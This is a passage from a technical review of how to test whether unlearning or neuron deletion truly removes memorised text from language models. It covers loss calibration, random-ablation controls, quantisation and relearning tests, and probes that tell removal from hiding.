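Calibration would not correct the probabilities of five tokens that are unlikely only in one passage. Researchers have to look at the losses of individual tokens to find these. Shilov and colleagues plotted them for new biology articles after deleting the biology neurons. Many tokens had higher losses than in models trained on filtered data, and the higher average did not come from a few extreme values.

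Memorised text allows a more exact comparison, because the edited and reference models can predict the same tokens of the same story. For each token, the researcher can subtract the reference model's log-probability from the edited model's. If all memory of the story is gone, the differences should scatter around zero, because even two models that never trained on the story disagree about individual tokens. Comparing two reference models would show how much disagreement is normal. In the passage with five ruined tokens, the differences would be positive for most of the other 45, even though the two models' average log-probabilities match.

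### Comparing methods at the same general ability

Most deletion methods have a setting that controls how severe the edit is, such as the number of neurons to switch off. A more severe edit usually causes more forgetting and more degradation, so comparing methods at only one setting each can favour the more severe edit. Ghosal and colleagues therefore vary the number of neurons that the localisation methods remove and plot forgetting against degradation. If one method's curve shows more forgetting at every level of degradation, that method is better whichever setting a developer prefers.

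Shilov and colleagues draw such curves from snapshots taken throughout training. In their experiment with English and Spanish stories, they left 1 per cent of the Spanish stories unlabelled and compared selective gradient masking with a filter that removed the other 99 per cent. The masked model was weaker on English, ending training with a loss that the filtered model had reached after 80 per cent of training. This weakness does not fully explain its higher loss on Spanish, because the masked model still had a higher loss on Spanish when the two were compared at the same loss on English. They found the same pattern on Wikipedia with biology as the target, and again with military topics.

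When a method is meant to delete memorised text, the same plot should include an ordinary model from an earlier point in training. The earlier model has memorised less and generalises less well, and producing it requires no extra training. If the deletion method offers no better trade-off than stopping training early, it has not separated memorisation from generalisation.

Equal differences in loss can also represent very different amounts of learning. As Shilov and colleagues point out, reducing a loss from 10 to 9 takes much less data and computation than reducing it from 3 to 2. Converted into computation, the masked model's loss on biology after deletion matched that of an ordinary model trained with 1 per cent of the computation. The figure for the filtered models was 4 or 5 per cent, which is four or five times as much.

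When the target is a memorised text rather than a subject area, the loss should stop at the reference level, so a plot of forgetting against degradation should mark that level. Without that mark, the plot shows which method removes more for the same damage, but not whether any method removes enough or too much.

### Measuring what is left as equivalent exposure

Shilov and colleagues also express the remaining information as an amount of training text, which they call leakage. In the same experiment with two languages, they proceeded as follows:

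1. Train several ordinary models on all the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish, and record each model's loss on new Spanish stories.
2. Train a model with selective gradient masking, leaving some of the Spanish unlabelled, and delete its designated weights.
3. Find how much Spanish an ordinary model would need for the same loss, interpolating between the two nearest models.
4. Divide this amount by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the masked model's training data.

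With 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7 per cent. For the largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. A filter has a leakage of 100 per cent by definition, because an ordinary model learns normally from any Spanish that the filter misses.

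Shilov and colleagues did not calibrate the losses in this test. Any general damage from the deletion would raise the loss on Spanish and so make leakage look smaller than it was. They also measured the loss on new Spanish stories, so the test does not show whether the model could still recite any that it trained on.

The same idea could apply to a repeated story if researchers counted copies instead of tokens. They would need a curve of loss against number of copies under ordinary training, which the Hubble models can provide for their inserted texts. If a story appeared 128 times and its loss after deletion matched the typical loss for stories that appeared four times, the model would retain the equivalent of four copies. No isolation study appears to have reported this measurement.

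The number of copies would be more informative than a percentage. Four out of 128 is only 3 per cent, but a model may learn much of the wording from the first few copies. Borkar and colleagues found that the loss on some sequences that models later memorised started high and fell quickly after a single gradient step. For such a sequence, even a small percentage of the copies could leave most of the text in the model.

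### Random parts of the same size

Switching off enough neurons raises a model's loss on almost any text, so a rise after ablating P is weak evidence of isolation unless ablating other parts of the same size raises the loss less. The usual control is to ablate random neurons. For example, *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons linked to grammatical categories, about 1.1 per cent of the model's MLP neurons. Switching them off changed the category of the predicted next word in 41.2 per cent of cases. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer changed it in about 3.6 per cent.

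Comparison with a single random set of neurons is not enough, because the results can vary greatly. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tested 16 elements of the Python programming language in a model with 1.5 billion weights. For each element, Wilam zeroed the 5 per cent of MLP neurons that responded most strongly to it and measured the loss at points where Python's grammar determines the next token, then did the same with 200 random sets of equal size. In the fully pretrained model, zeroing the chosen neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing the average random set. The difference was 5.95 nats for the "try" statement, but for two elements the chosen neurons' effect was no larger than the random average.

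A few of the random sets did far more damage than the rest, so Wilam does not express the results as multiples of their standard deviation. Ranking is another way to deal with such extremes. If N random sets include k that raise the loss at least as much as the chosen part does, the probability of such a high rank by chance is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

The lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent, with 200 random sets, and 50 per cent with only one.

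Random neurons must also resemble the chosen ones in other respects. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) studies "keystone" neurons, whose removal makes a language model collapse. To test several simpler explanations for the collapse, the paper removes random neurons from the same modules, removes neurons with unusually large weights, and increases the number of random neurons to see how many it takes to do equal damage. It also replaces the keystone neurons with others from the same layer instead of setting them to zero. Removing random neurons from the same modules did limited damage. Removing those with large weights did more, but didn't cause a complete collapse.

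The chosen neurons and the random ones also have to be switched off in the same way. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) compared several methods of switching off random attention neurons in two models. Replacing their activations with randomly sampled ones did by far the most damage. Setting each neuron to zero or to its average did much less, and setting it to its most common value did the least. A researcher who zeroed the chosen neurons but resampled the random ones could therefore make almost any choice look harmless.

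To support a claim of isolation, a test should measure both sequence forgetting and model degradation for the random sets. A good choice of P produces strong forgetting with little degradation. If recitation had been the only measure, the attention heads that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off at random would have looked like a better choice than the ones they selected. In the Pythia experiment, Eichin and colleagues also zeroed random sets of weights as a baseline, and counted how many of the model's predicted tokens changed on ordinary text. That count can reveal disturbances that barely affect the average loss.

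Random ablation is a weak control for memorisation sinks. Training prepares the model to work with most of the sinks off, but it never switches off the shared neurons. Deleting shared neurons would therefore almost certainly do more damage than deleting an equal number of sinks, whatever the sinks contained. A fairer control is a model trained with the same number of sinks, but with a new random selection of them switched on each time a document appears. Ghosal and colleagues ran a partial version of this control by giving repeated stories the wrong identifier half the time.

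### Other memorised text

A part can also pass the random test because the model needs it to recite any memorised text. Deleting such a part would stop the model from reciting the chosen text and leave ordinary predictions mostly unchanged, but the wording would still be stored. Comparing the chosen text with ordinary new text cannot reveal this, so the test also needs unrelated memorised text that the deletion should not affect.

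If the model gets worse only on the chosen text, P is at least specific to that text. If it also gets worse on other memorised text but not on new text, P may be a step in all recitation, or a place where the model stores many texts together. Chang and colleagues included such a comparison in their deletion tests.

Eichin and colleagues compared their memorised sequences with two groups that the model could not recite, one of rare sequences and one of sequences that had appeared more than five times. The frequent group shows whether an edit harms repeated text in general or only text that the model has memorised. But neither group can show whether the edit harms all recitation, because the model could recite neither. They also chose which weights to zero using the same 64 memorised sequences on which they then tested the result. In another result, zeroing a single attention head in the first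 layer left only 6 of the 64 sequences recitable and raised the loss on the other groups by about 0.25 nats. Testing on memorised sequences that played no part in choosing the weights would have shown how far the effect extends.

With memorisation sinks, other repeated stories can serve as this control if the developer switches off only one story's sinks, but not if the developer deletes the whole pool, which is supposed to remove every repeated document. The loss on that one story should rise to the reference level, while the loss on the others should stay near zero, apart from the effect of the sinks they share with it. The developer could also test the link between the story and its sinks by switching off an equal number of sinks that the story does not use, which should have little effect on its loss.

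The measurements complement one another because an edit that passes one for the wrong reason will often fail another. All of them are taken on the model after deletion, so only further training can test how easily the text comes back.

| Measurement | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction rate | That a text is still recoverable | That a text is gone |
| Sequence forgetting | That recall of the text depends on P | How much of the memorised text is left |
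| Share of the gap closed | How close the loss is to that of a reference model | Whether errors in different tokens or texts cancel out |
| Model degradation | Damage to average prediction of new text | Damage to arithmetic or rare facts |
| Calibrated loss | Whether a general shift in word probabilities explains the rise | Whether a few tokens in one passage explain it |
| Losses of individual tokens | Whether forgetting extends over the whole text | Whether the text is merely harder to retrieve |
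| Trade-off curve | Which method forgets more for the same damage | Whether any method reaches the reference level, unless the plot marks it |
| Leakage | How much ordinary training would leave the same loss | Whether general damage has raised that loss |
| Random parts of equal size | Whether P matters more than a part chosen by chance | Whether P stores the text or only helps to recall it |
| Unrelated memorised text | Whether the effect is specific to the chosen text | Whether other parts also hold the chosen text |

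## Tests that tell removal from hiding

Suppose a developer adds a small component to a model that detects the opening of a memorised story and replaces the model's predictions with those of a reference model. The loss on the story now matches the reference model's loss on every token, and nothing changes for other text. But the weights that hold the story are unchanged, and switching the component off brings the story back. Measuring the loss more carefully would not reveal this, so a test for removal has to change something, such as switching off a component, and check whether the text returns.

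To test whether editing a model has removed a text or only hidden it, researchers can change the prompt, make a small change to the weights that carries no information about the text, or train the model further. The text is hidden if any of these methods recovers more of it from the edited model than from a reference model, and removed if none of them can. The comparison is necessary because a long prompt or enough training can itself supply much of the text.

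Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a formal definition of removal for single facts:

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Y is the answer to a question that nobody could settle by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The trained weights are θ, and the unlearning procedure U turns them into the edited weights U(θ). The mutual information I(Y; U(θ)) measures how much the edited weights reveal about the answer, and removal requires it to be zero. If the true year had been 1949 and the training data had said so, the edited weights should have come out the same, apart from chance. An edit that made the model always pick the wrong year would fail this definition, because anyone who knew of the edit could work out the right year.

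Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model. Recovering the information proves that it was there, but failing to recover it shows only that a particular attempt did not find it.

### Filters that block exact copies

An output filter is a clear case of hiding. GitHub's code assistant Copilot has an option to block suggestions that match public code, which in 2022 applied to matches of roughly 150 characters. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found that Copilot still produced memorised code when the prompt was in a different style. For example, the code had French variable names, or every line was marked as a comment.

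They then built a stricter filter for GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a 10-token sequence that occurs at least 10 times in the training data. If so, the filter forces a different token. The outputs became less similar to the training text, but some were still near-copies with a spelling error, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". In 0.16 per cent of cases, the filtered output was noticeably closer to the original than the unfiltered one. Presumably, changing a token can return the model to the original wording, as the correct 37th token would have done for the Pythia passage described earlier.

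A filter that blocks exact copies of memorised sequences leaves every weight unchanged, so it removes nothing from the model. Yet the filtered model would score zero on a test that counts such copies, the same as a model that had never trained on the text.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, a study of image generators, call this kind of result behavioural suppression and define it as

$$P\big(\mathrm{sim}(x,D_f)\ge\delta\big)\le\varepsilon$$

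Here x is an output of the model, D_f is the data it should forget, sim measures similarity, and δ and ε are thresholds that the researcher chooses. Ippolito and colleagues' filter can meet this definition if sim counts only exact copies, but can fail it if sim also counts near-copies. The definition sets no condition on the weights, and Mandal and Gottwald point out that a model can meet it and still contain the data.

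### Whether further training counts

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a user can recover it with a prompt, a password or some other trigger, without changing the weights. Otherwise it counts as erased, even if further training would restore it.

Dingeto supports this distinction with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal values. The model processes a multiple-choice question, and the probe picks the option whose internal values look most like those of correct answers to other questions. On a model trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a password, the probe still found the right answer 93 per cent of the time. On another model, the probe's accuracy fell from 85 to 39 per cent after the unlearning method RMU was applied. That is close to the 35 per cent it reached on questions the model had never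 been able to answer, so by Dingeto's criterion RMU erases knowledge.

By the stricter criterion, unlearning mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it. Deeb and Roger applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, and brief further training restored at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. Dingeto does not dispute that light fine-tuning can restore knowledge, so the disagreement is about what to call the result.

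The weaker criterion can be enough for a company that keeps its model's weights private, since its users can only write prompts. It is still hard to verify, because nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger mention that RMU had held up well against many automated attacks before other researchers got past it with manually written prompts. For a model with public weights, or for a court that asks whether the weights contain a copy, the test must also check whether further training can recover the removed material.

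Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three levels of unlearning: behavioural suppression, weakening of the model's internal representation of the information, and true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one retrained without the data. They conclude that none of the method families they review achieves true forgetting. They list behavioural suppression as a sufficient defence for copyrighted text, since the threat they consider is someone getting the model to reproduce it. Suppression would not satisfy the Munich court, whose ruling also covered the copy inside the model.

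### Rounding the weights

Developers often store a finished model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which is called quantisation. With 4 bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values. Rounding the weights adds no information about any text, so if a supposedly deleted text returns afterwards, it must still have been in the weights before rounding.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that rounding a model's weights can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. At full precision, models edited with unlearning methods designed to preserve general ability retained 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When their weights were rounded to 4 bits, they retained 83 per cent.

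*QUAIL* (2026) explains how this happens. With N bits, the distance between neighbouring values is

$$\Delta=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^{N}}$$

Suppose a table's weights range from −0.08 to 0.08, and unlearning moves one of them from 0.0312 to 0.0321. At 4 bits, the gap between rounded values, Δ, is 0.01, so both numbers round to 0.03 and the edit disappears. At 8 bits, Δ is 0.000625, and they round to different values. A change of this size has about a 9 per cent chance of surviving 4-bit rounding, if the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounded values. Unlearning methods that protect general ability tend to make many small changes, and rounding can undo most of them.

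Newer methods often pass this test. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent return of forgotten knowledge after rounding to 8 or 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) includes the right control, a model retrained without the text and then rounded in the same way. On four measures of what the models retained, rounding changed the retrained model's scores by between −5.9 and +2.8 points, and the edited model's by between −5.4 and +9.4. The largest rise took the edited model from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the retrained model's 35.4. But this rise is larger than any in the retrained model's scores, which could mean that a little of the information was hidden. On another measure, the edit overshot, leaving the edited model at 0.9 compared with the retrained model's 14.0.

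Passing the rounding test shows only that the edit was too large for rounding to undo. The test is almost meaningless for methods that delete whole neurons, such as memorisation sinks. The deleted weights are all zero, so they round to the same number, and rounding cannot restore their original values. If such a model still contains the text, the text is in the other weights.

### Why a relearning test needs a reference model

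A relearning test trains the edited model a little further and measures how fast the text returns. That it returns at all proves very little, because any model can learn a story it has never trained on. Only a head start is evidence of hiding. Let n be the number of training steps a model needs to bring its loss on the text down to a chosen level. The head start then shows in the ratio

$$R=\frac{n_{\text{edited}}}{n_{\text{ref}}}$$

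A ratio well below 1 means that the edited model kept something that made relearning easier. Deeb and Roger criticise earlier relearning tests for lacking a reliable baseline. Without one, a researcher who sees a model relearn a text in 50 steps cannot tell whether that is fast or slow.

Shilov and colleagues had suitable baselines in their Wikipedia experiment, in which selective gradient masking had confined knowledge of biology to certain neurons and attention heads. They trained each model further on equal parts of biology and other text, until its loss on biology was as low as an ordinary model's.

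| Model | Steps needed | Biology tokens used | R, relative to the strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model after unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million | 0.93 |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles (strict filter) | 350 | 92 million | 1 |
| Selective gradient masking, designated weights deleted | 350 | 92 million | 1 |

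The masked model had trained on every biology article, but it took as long to relearn the subject as a model that had trained on none of them took to learn it. An ordinary model treated with RMU relearned the subject much faster.

The masked model's slight weakness on general topics could also have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier snapshots of the filtered models, from steps 8,000 and 8,500 of about 9,700, whose loss on general topics matched the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model needed about as many steps to relearn as the model trained without biology articles, and for roughly the first 100 steps it relearned more slowly than the model with the strict filter. General weakness therefore does not explain its slow relearning.

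This check also gave some evidence of hiding. The masked model's loss on biology at first fell faster than the loss of the model trained without biology articles, and the two curves met only later. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the deletion removed some of the biology only superficially. The number of steps to a final level doesn't show this early difference, so a relearning test should compare the whole curves.

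The experiment is also far from a test of memorised text, because the models were relearning a subject. The 92 million tokens are about two thirds of all the biology in the original training data. Any model can learn a single story in a few steps, so it is hard to tell whether an edited model had a head start. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a tiny model to recite a made-up secret and then edited it to stop. The secret came back after one step of training on it, and they conclude that the edit had not removed it. But by the same procedure even the unedited model needed two steps, and they give no figure for a model that had never trained on the secret. Counting steps is too coarse to detect a head start here. With a smaller learning rate, relearning would take more steps, and the researcher could compare the models' losses after each one.

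Results can also differ between datasets. Mandal and Gottwald made image generators forget one class of images, then compared how quickly they relearned it with how quickly a model retrained without that class learned it. The edited model was slower than the retrained one with handwritten digits but faster with photographs of faces. Mandal and Gottwald take the first result as a sign of successful unlearning and the second as a sign that the faces were still encoded in the model.

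Slow relearning is limited evidence of removal, because an edit can make a model harder to train without removing anything. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make models harder to train. After searching widely over learning rates and training lengths, they reached the same accuracy with the RepNoise model as by fine-tuning the original. A fair test therefore trains the edited model and the reference model each with the settings under which it relearns fastest.

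### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger's own design avoids teaching the model the answers that it tests. It has four steps:

1. Choose facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Train the edited model on a random part of the facts, T.
4. Test it on the remaining facts, V.

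If the edit had removed the facts from the model, training on some of them (T) could not bring back the others (V). If the edit only made the model less likely to give answers of this kind, training on T can undo that for V too.

They used three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, and questions from the MMLU and WMDP benchmarks. T had 628 questions and V had 157. For each method, they calculated

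$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the edited model after training on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after training on }T}$$

The recovery rate was above 88 per cent for all three unlearning methods on all three sets. This ratio somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing alone scores about 25 per cent. If the original model scores 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means that 79 per cent of its accuracy above chance came back. Training often restored the facts even after unlearning severe enough to damage the model's other abilities, so the need to protect those abilities does not explain why the methods failed to remove the facts.

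Results differed for facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years and fine-tuned the model on them before unlearning. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. A model that had never trained on the birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after training on T. If the original model got nearly all of them right, those two methods came close to removal by this test. Benchmarks that insert facts by fine-tuning, as many do, may therefore make an unlearning method look better than it would on text from pretraining.

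They also checked that the test can detect information known to be hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the chosen birthdays fell to 35 per cent, although the weights that had learned them were unchanged. After training on T, it quickly returned to 83 per cent. A similar check would strengthen any test for removal, because a negative result cannot establish removal if the test also misses information known to be present.

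Deeb and Roger accept that their test could miss some hiding. If an edit hid each fact separately, revealing some would not reveal the others. This is likely with memorised stories, because an edit can disrupt a few tokens in each one.

The design could also test for stories, with some changes. A researcher would delete 100 repeated stories from a model, train the edited model on 80 of them, and measure its loss on the other 20. Unlike the birthdays, the stories aren't independent, so the researcher would need to give the same extra training to a model that had never trained on any of them and compare the two. Ghosal and colleagues ran a test close to this one, with further training on part of the Harry Potter books.

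### Shared sentence form

The result of such a test also depends on the text used for the extra training. A model can recover forgotten material when developers fine-tune it on harmless data for another purpose. Earlier work attributed this to similarity in topic, so a model made to forget Harry Potter would recover the most if it trained on other text about Harry Potter.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in the evidence that training on related text restores more unlearned material than training on unrelated text. In the benchmark behind that evidence, models trained for one pass over sets of different sizes, so models with larger sets took more steps. The amount recovered also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the researchers measured it. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and used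 the highest recovery at any point, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") restored about as much as passages about the characters.

They then separated topic from sentence form. Their models had learned facts about 200 made-up authors and had to forget ten of them, and the test asked for those authors' full names. One training set had other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, in the same form as the test questions, but of different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are in form, Yoon and colleagues used

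$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where d is the number of single-character changes that turn one sentence into the other, and |s| is a sentence's length. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set with the same form and 0.23 for the set on the same authors.

Training on the set with the same form consistently restored more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, training on questions about the forgotten authors restored no names, however long it lasted, while a few steps on name questions about other authors brought the names back. This is strong evidence of hiding, because the questions that restored the names did not contain them, although the questions about the forgotten authors often did. The names must have come from the weights, and the edit had mainly suppressed a way of answering.

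A relearning test that uses only text on the same subject can therefore miss a lot. For memorised stories, the extra training should include other text in the same form, ideally stories that the model had memorised and that were also deleted. Yoon and colleagues reduced this kind of recovery by paraphrasing the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning. That makes the names harder to recover, but it may only hide them more thoroughly. A comparison with a retrained model would be needed to find out.

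### A probe for memorised text

A probe tests for signs of the text in the model's internal values as the model processes a prompt. Unlike relearning tests, it does not change the model. However, a simple probe is almost certain to succeed, because a classifier trained to tell one memorised passage from one other passage scores 100 per cent by detecting which words are in the prompt.

Rupa and Andy avoid this by testing the probe on passages it was not trained on:

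1. Take several texts that the model has memorised, such as software licences, and write a paraphrase of each that it has not memorised.
2. Put each of 24 neutral openings in front of every text, and record the internal values at the last token in every layer.
3. Leave out one memorised text and its paraphrase, and train a linear classifier to separate the other memorised texts from their paraphrases.
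4. Test the classifier on the pair left out, and repeat this for every pair.

If the probe succeeds, the memorised texts have something in common that does not depend on the words of any one of them. Two null tests measure how well it would do for other reasons. In one, Rupa and Andy shuffle the labels during training, which should give about 50 per cent. In the other, they replace each memorised text with a second paraphrase, so that nothing in the comparison is memorised. The second test is the more demanding. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, the probe could tell two sets of paraphrases apart with about 80 per cent accuracy. Rupa and Andy therefore subtract this accuracy from the main result and treat only the difference as a sign of memorisation:

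$$g=\text{accuracy}_{\text{memorised vs paraphrase}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{paraphrase vs paraphrase}}$$

In the last layer of the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, the two accuracies were 0.99 and 0.46, a difference of 0.54. Averaged over layers, g was 0.35 in this model, 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 in Mistral 7B.

As a third control, Rupa and Andy repeated the test on a Pythia model with random weights, which cannot have memorised anything. Its average g was 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same texts, so more than half of the average signal does not come from memorisation. They therefore rely on how the signal is distributed across layers instead of its average. With random weights, the signal was strongest in the first layer and had vanished by the last, while in the trained model it peaked at 0.64 in the fourth layer and was still 0.24 in the last.

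### What five unlearning methods left behind

Rupa and Andy applied five published unlearning methods to a tiny transformer that had learned to recite one secret. Four of them stopped the recitation, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 100 per cent after all five. They also tried four of the methods on Pythia, where the probe's accuracy in the last layer was 0.929 before unlearning. It was unchanged after three of the methods and fell to 0.857 after RMU.

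These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. With a single secret, the probe has only one memorised text to separate from the rest. Rupa and Andy say that this saturates the probe by construction in a repeat with eight secrets, each in its own model. The Pythia scores correspond to 13 and 12 right answers out of 14, so they differ by one text. RMU also reduced the model's recall of the memorised texts by only 0.02 nats per token, so there is no reason to expect it to have changed the signal.

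A better experiment used a tiny model that had memorised nine secrets and a comparison model that never had. Rupa and Andy trained the first model to imitate the second. Afterwards, it assigned almost no probability to the secrets and predicted other text as well as before. But the probe still separated the memorised prompts from the others with 92 per cent accuracy, while its best result on the comparison model was 66 per cent. Training a model to match a reference model's output evidently does not make it match internally.

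### Familiarity or stored text

The signal a probe detects need not be the memorised text itself. Rupa and Andy deleted the direction that the probe relies on from the internal values of Pythia's fourth layer. In that layer, g fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the memorised texts, and its loss on them rose by at most 0.12 nats per token. They conclude that the signal is separate from the mechanism the model uses to recite, so tests of output cannot detect it.

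The same result suggests that the signal isn't stored text, because the model can recite a licence almost as well without it. The probe also works on passages it was never trained on, so it must rely on something many passages share, not the wording of any one of them. The signal may only mark a passage as familiar.

The probe's signal may not be specific to memorised text. The paraphrases include odd sentences such as "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions", so a probe that detects unnatural wording would separate them from real licences. Comparing two sets of paraphrases does not rule this out, because both are unnatural. Rupa and Andy also compared 30 real documents that Pythia had memorised from its training data with real documents it had not memorised. The difference reached 0.41, so odd wording cannot be the whole explanation. But the memorised documents, nearly all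 of them computer code, could also be more predictable than the controls. Testing a model trained without the memorised documents would show how much of the signal remains when it has not memorised them.

Even a sign of familiarity with a passage matters under the strict definition of removal, because it shows that the passage was in the training data, which a reference model would not reveal. A privacy regulator might care about that. A publisher who wants a book deleted would need evidence from relearning tests, because familiarity does not show that anyone could recover the wording.

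A probe can fail to detect a text that the model still holds. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia until it could recite a new sentence almost perfectly, but their probe for memorised passages, trained on naturally memorised text, scored 50 per cent on the sentence in nearly every layer. Dingeto's probe, which tests for the right answer instead, fell almost to its baseline after RMU, although Deeb and Roger's results suggest that the knowledge was still recoverable. A probe examines only the values that the model computes for a given prompt, so it can miss text held in weights that don't affect those values.

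### Accuracy below chance

A probe can also seem to show complete erasure when the signal is as strong as ever. Rupa and Andy used an unlearning method that trains a model to make memorised and paraphrased texts look alike to the probe. A new probe trained on the last layer of the edited model had zero accuracy on texts left out of the probe's training. An auditor looking for a low score might mistake this for complete erasure.

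A probe with no information would be right about half the time. To be wrong every time, it needs a signal that separates the two groups perfectly, just as the model that always picks the wrong founding year reveals the right one. Reversing the probe's answers gives 100 per cent accuracy. Rupa and Andy therefore report

$$\text{acc}^{\pm}=\max(\text{acc},\,1-\text{acc})$$

The correction also raises the chance level above 0.5, because it turns every score below 0.5 into one above it. In a simulation with seven left-out texts, a useless probe averaged 0.66. The right comparison is with probes trained on shuffled labels and corrected the same way.

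### Results that would justify the word "removed"

A claim of removal needs several reference models, to allow for chance differences between them. The edited model should fall within their normal range on all of the following:

1. **Changed prompts.** With shifted, shortened and reworded prompts, the edited model gives the text no more probability than the reference models do, counting near-copies as well as exact ones.
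2. **Lower precision.** Rounding the weights changes its loss on the text no more than it changes theirs.
3. **Relearning the text.** When all the models train on the text, their loss curves match from the first steps, starting from equal general ability and using the fastest settings for each.
4. **Relearning other texts.** Training on some of the deleted texts, or on text in the same form, improves its predictions of the remaining deleted texts no more than it improves theirs.
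5. **Probes.** A newly trained probe, with its answers reversed if necessary, separates the deleted texts from similar unseen ones no better than it does in the reference models.

The same tests should also detect text that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model. If they do, and the edited model passes all five, it is reasonable to call the text "removed", though a stronger test could still show otherwise. If the edited model fails only the last test, the wording is probably gone, but a trace of the text's presence in training remains. A clear head start in relearning the text is enough to rule out calling it "removed", even if no prompt has ever brought it back.

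## Running the test on real training data

Ghosal and colleagues called their larger runs a proof of concept on real data. Most of the training text was ordinary web text, but the documents they repeated and then tried to delete came from TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories in simple English. These stories are so similar that a model can learn from the others most of what it needs to predict any one of them.

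The documents people want deleted are more varied. A novel keeps the same characters, places and style for 100,000 tokens or more. Knowing these helps predict the rest of the book but little else, and the TinyStories runs do not show whether a model would store such knowledge in the sinks. News agencies' reports appear on many sites with different headlines and small cuts. Source code mixes a project's own logic with boilerplate that thousands of other files share. In a document with personal data, a phone number may be the only part that matters, and it hardly affects the document's average loss.

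Natural memorisation also happens on a larger scale. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, and Cooper and colleagues show that it has memorised book passages too improbable for anyone to extract by sampling. According to heise online's *Autocomplete*, Stanford researchers extracted large parts of the same Harry Potter book from commercial models with private weights, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. If a model that has not memorised a 100,000-token novel has a loss of 1.5 nats per token on it, memorising the novel takes about 216,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, the 60 million sink weights in the small TinyStories experiment could hold about a thousand such novels at most.

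### Near-copies and quotations

Developers rarely know how often a model has trained on a text, because many of the copies are not exact. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy adds to memorisation. They generated passages of 100 tokens, tossed a coin to decide whether to include each one, and continued training existing models on data that contained the chosen passages and altered copies of them. They then measured how well the model's token probabilities separated the included passages from the others. They repeated the experiment with exact copies to find how many had the same effect as the altered ones, and from this calculated the effect of one altered copy relative to an exact copy. The table gives the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

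| Change to the passage | Value of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 20-token pieces scattered through the training data | 0.48 |

The last row suggests that quotations matter even when no document contains the whole passage. Copies with tokens replaced by others that preserved the meaning were only slightly more effective than copies with tokens replaced at random, so the effect depends mainly on shared wording.

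Shilov and colleagues also counted near-copies in SlimPajama, the web collection that Ghosal and colleagues used for their larger runs. A passage with 1,000 exact copies there also has, on average, 3,000 copies that differ in about 10 per cent of their tokens. If each near-copy adds at least 0.6 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, as in the experiments, the near-copies together add more than the exact copies do.

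The memorisation sinks method chooses a document's sinks by hashing all its tokens, so a passage repeated in different documents trains with a different selection of sinks each time, as if it had the wrong identifier. The shared neurons then learn the passage as they would general text. This is a problem with SlimPajama because its creators had already removed duplicate documents, so most of the remaining exact copies of a passage must be inside different documents. Ghosal and colleagues measured memorisation of the repeated stories only, so their results do not show how much SlimPajama text the shared neurons memorised. Their program stores an identifier with every token, so it could give a quotation inside a longer document its own identifier, but Ghosal and colleagues did not try this.

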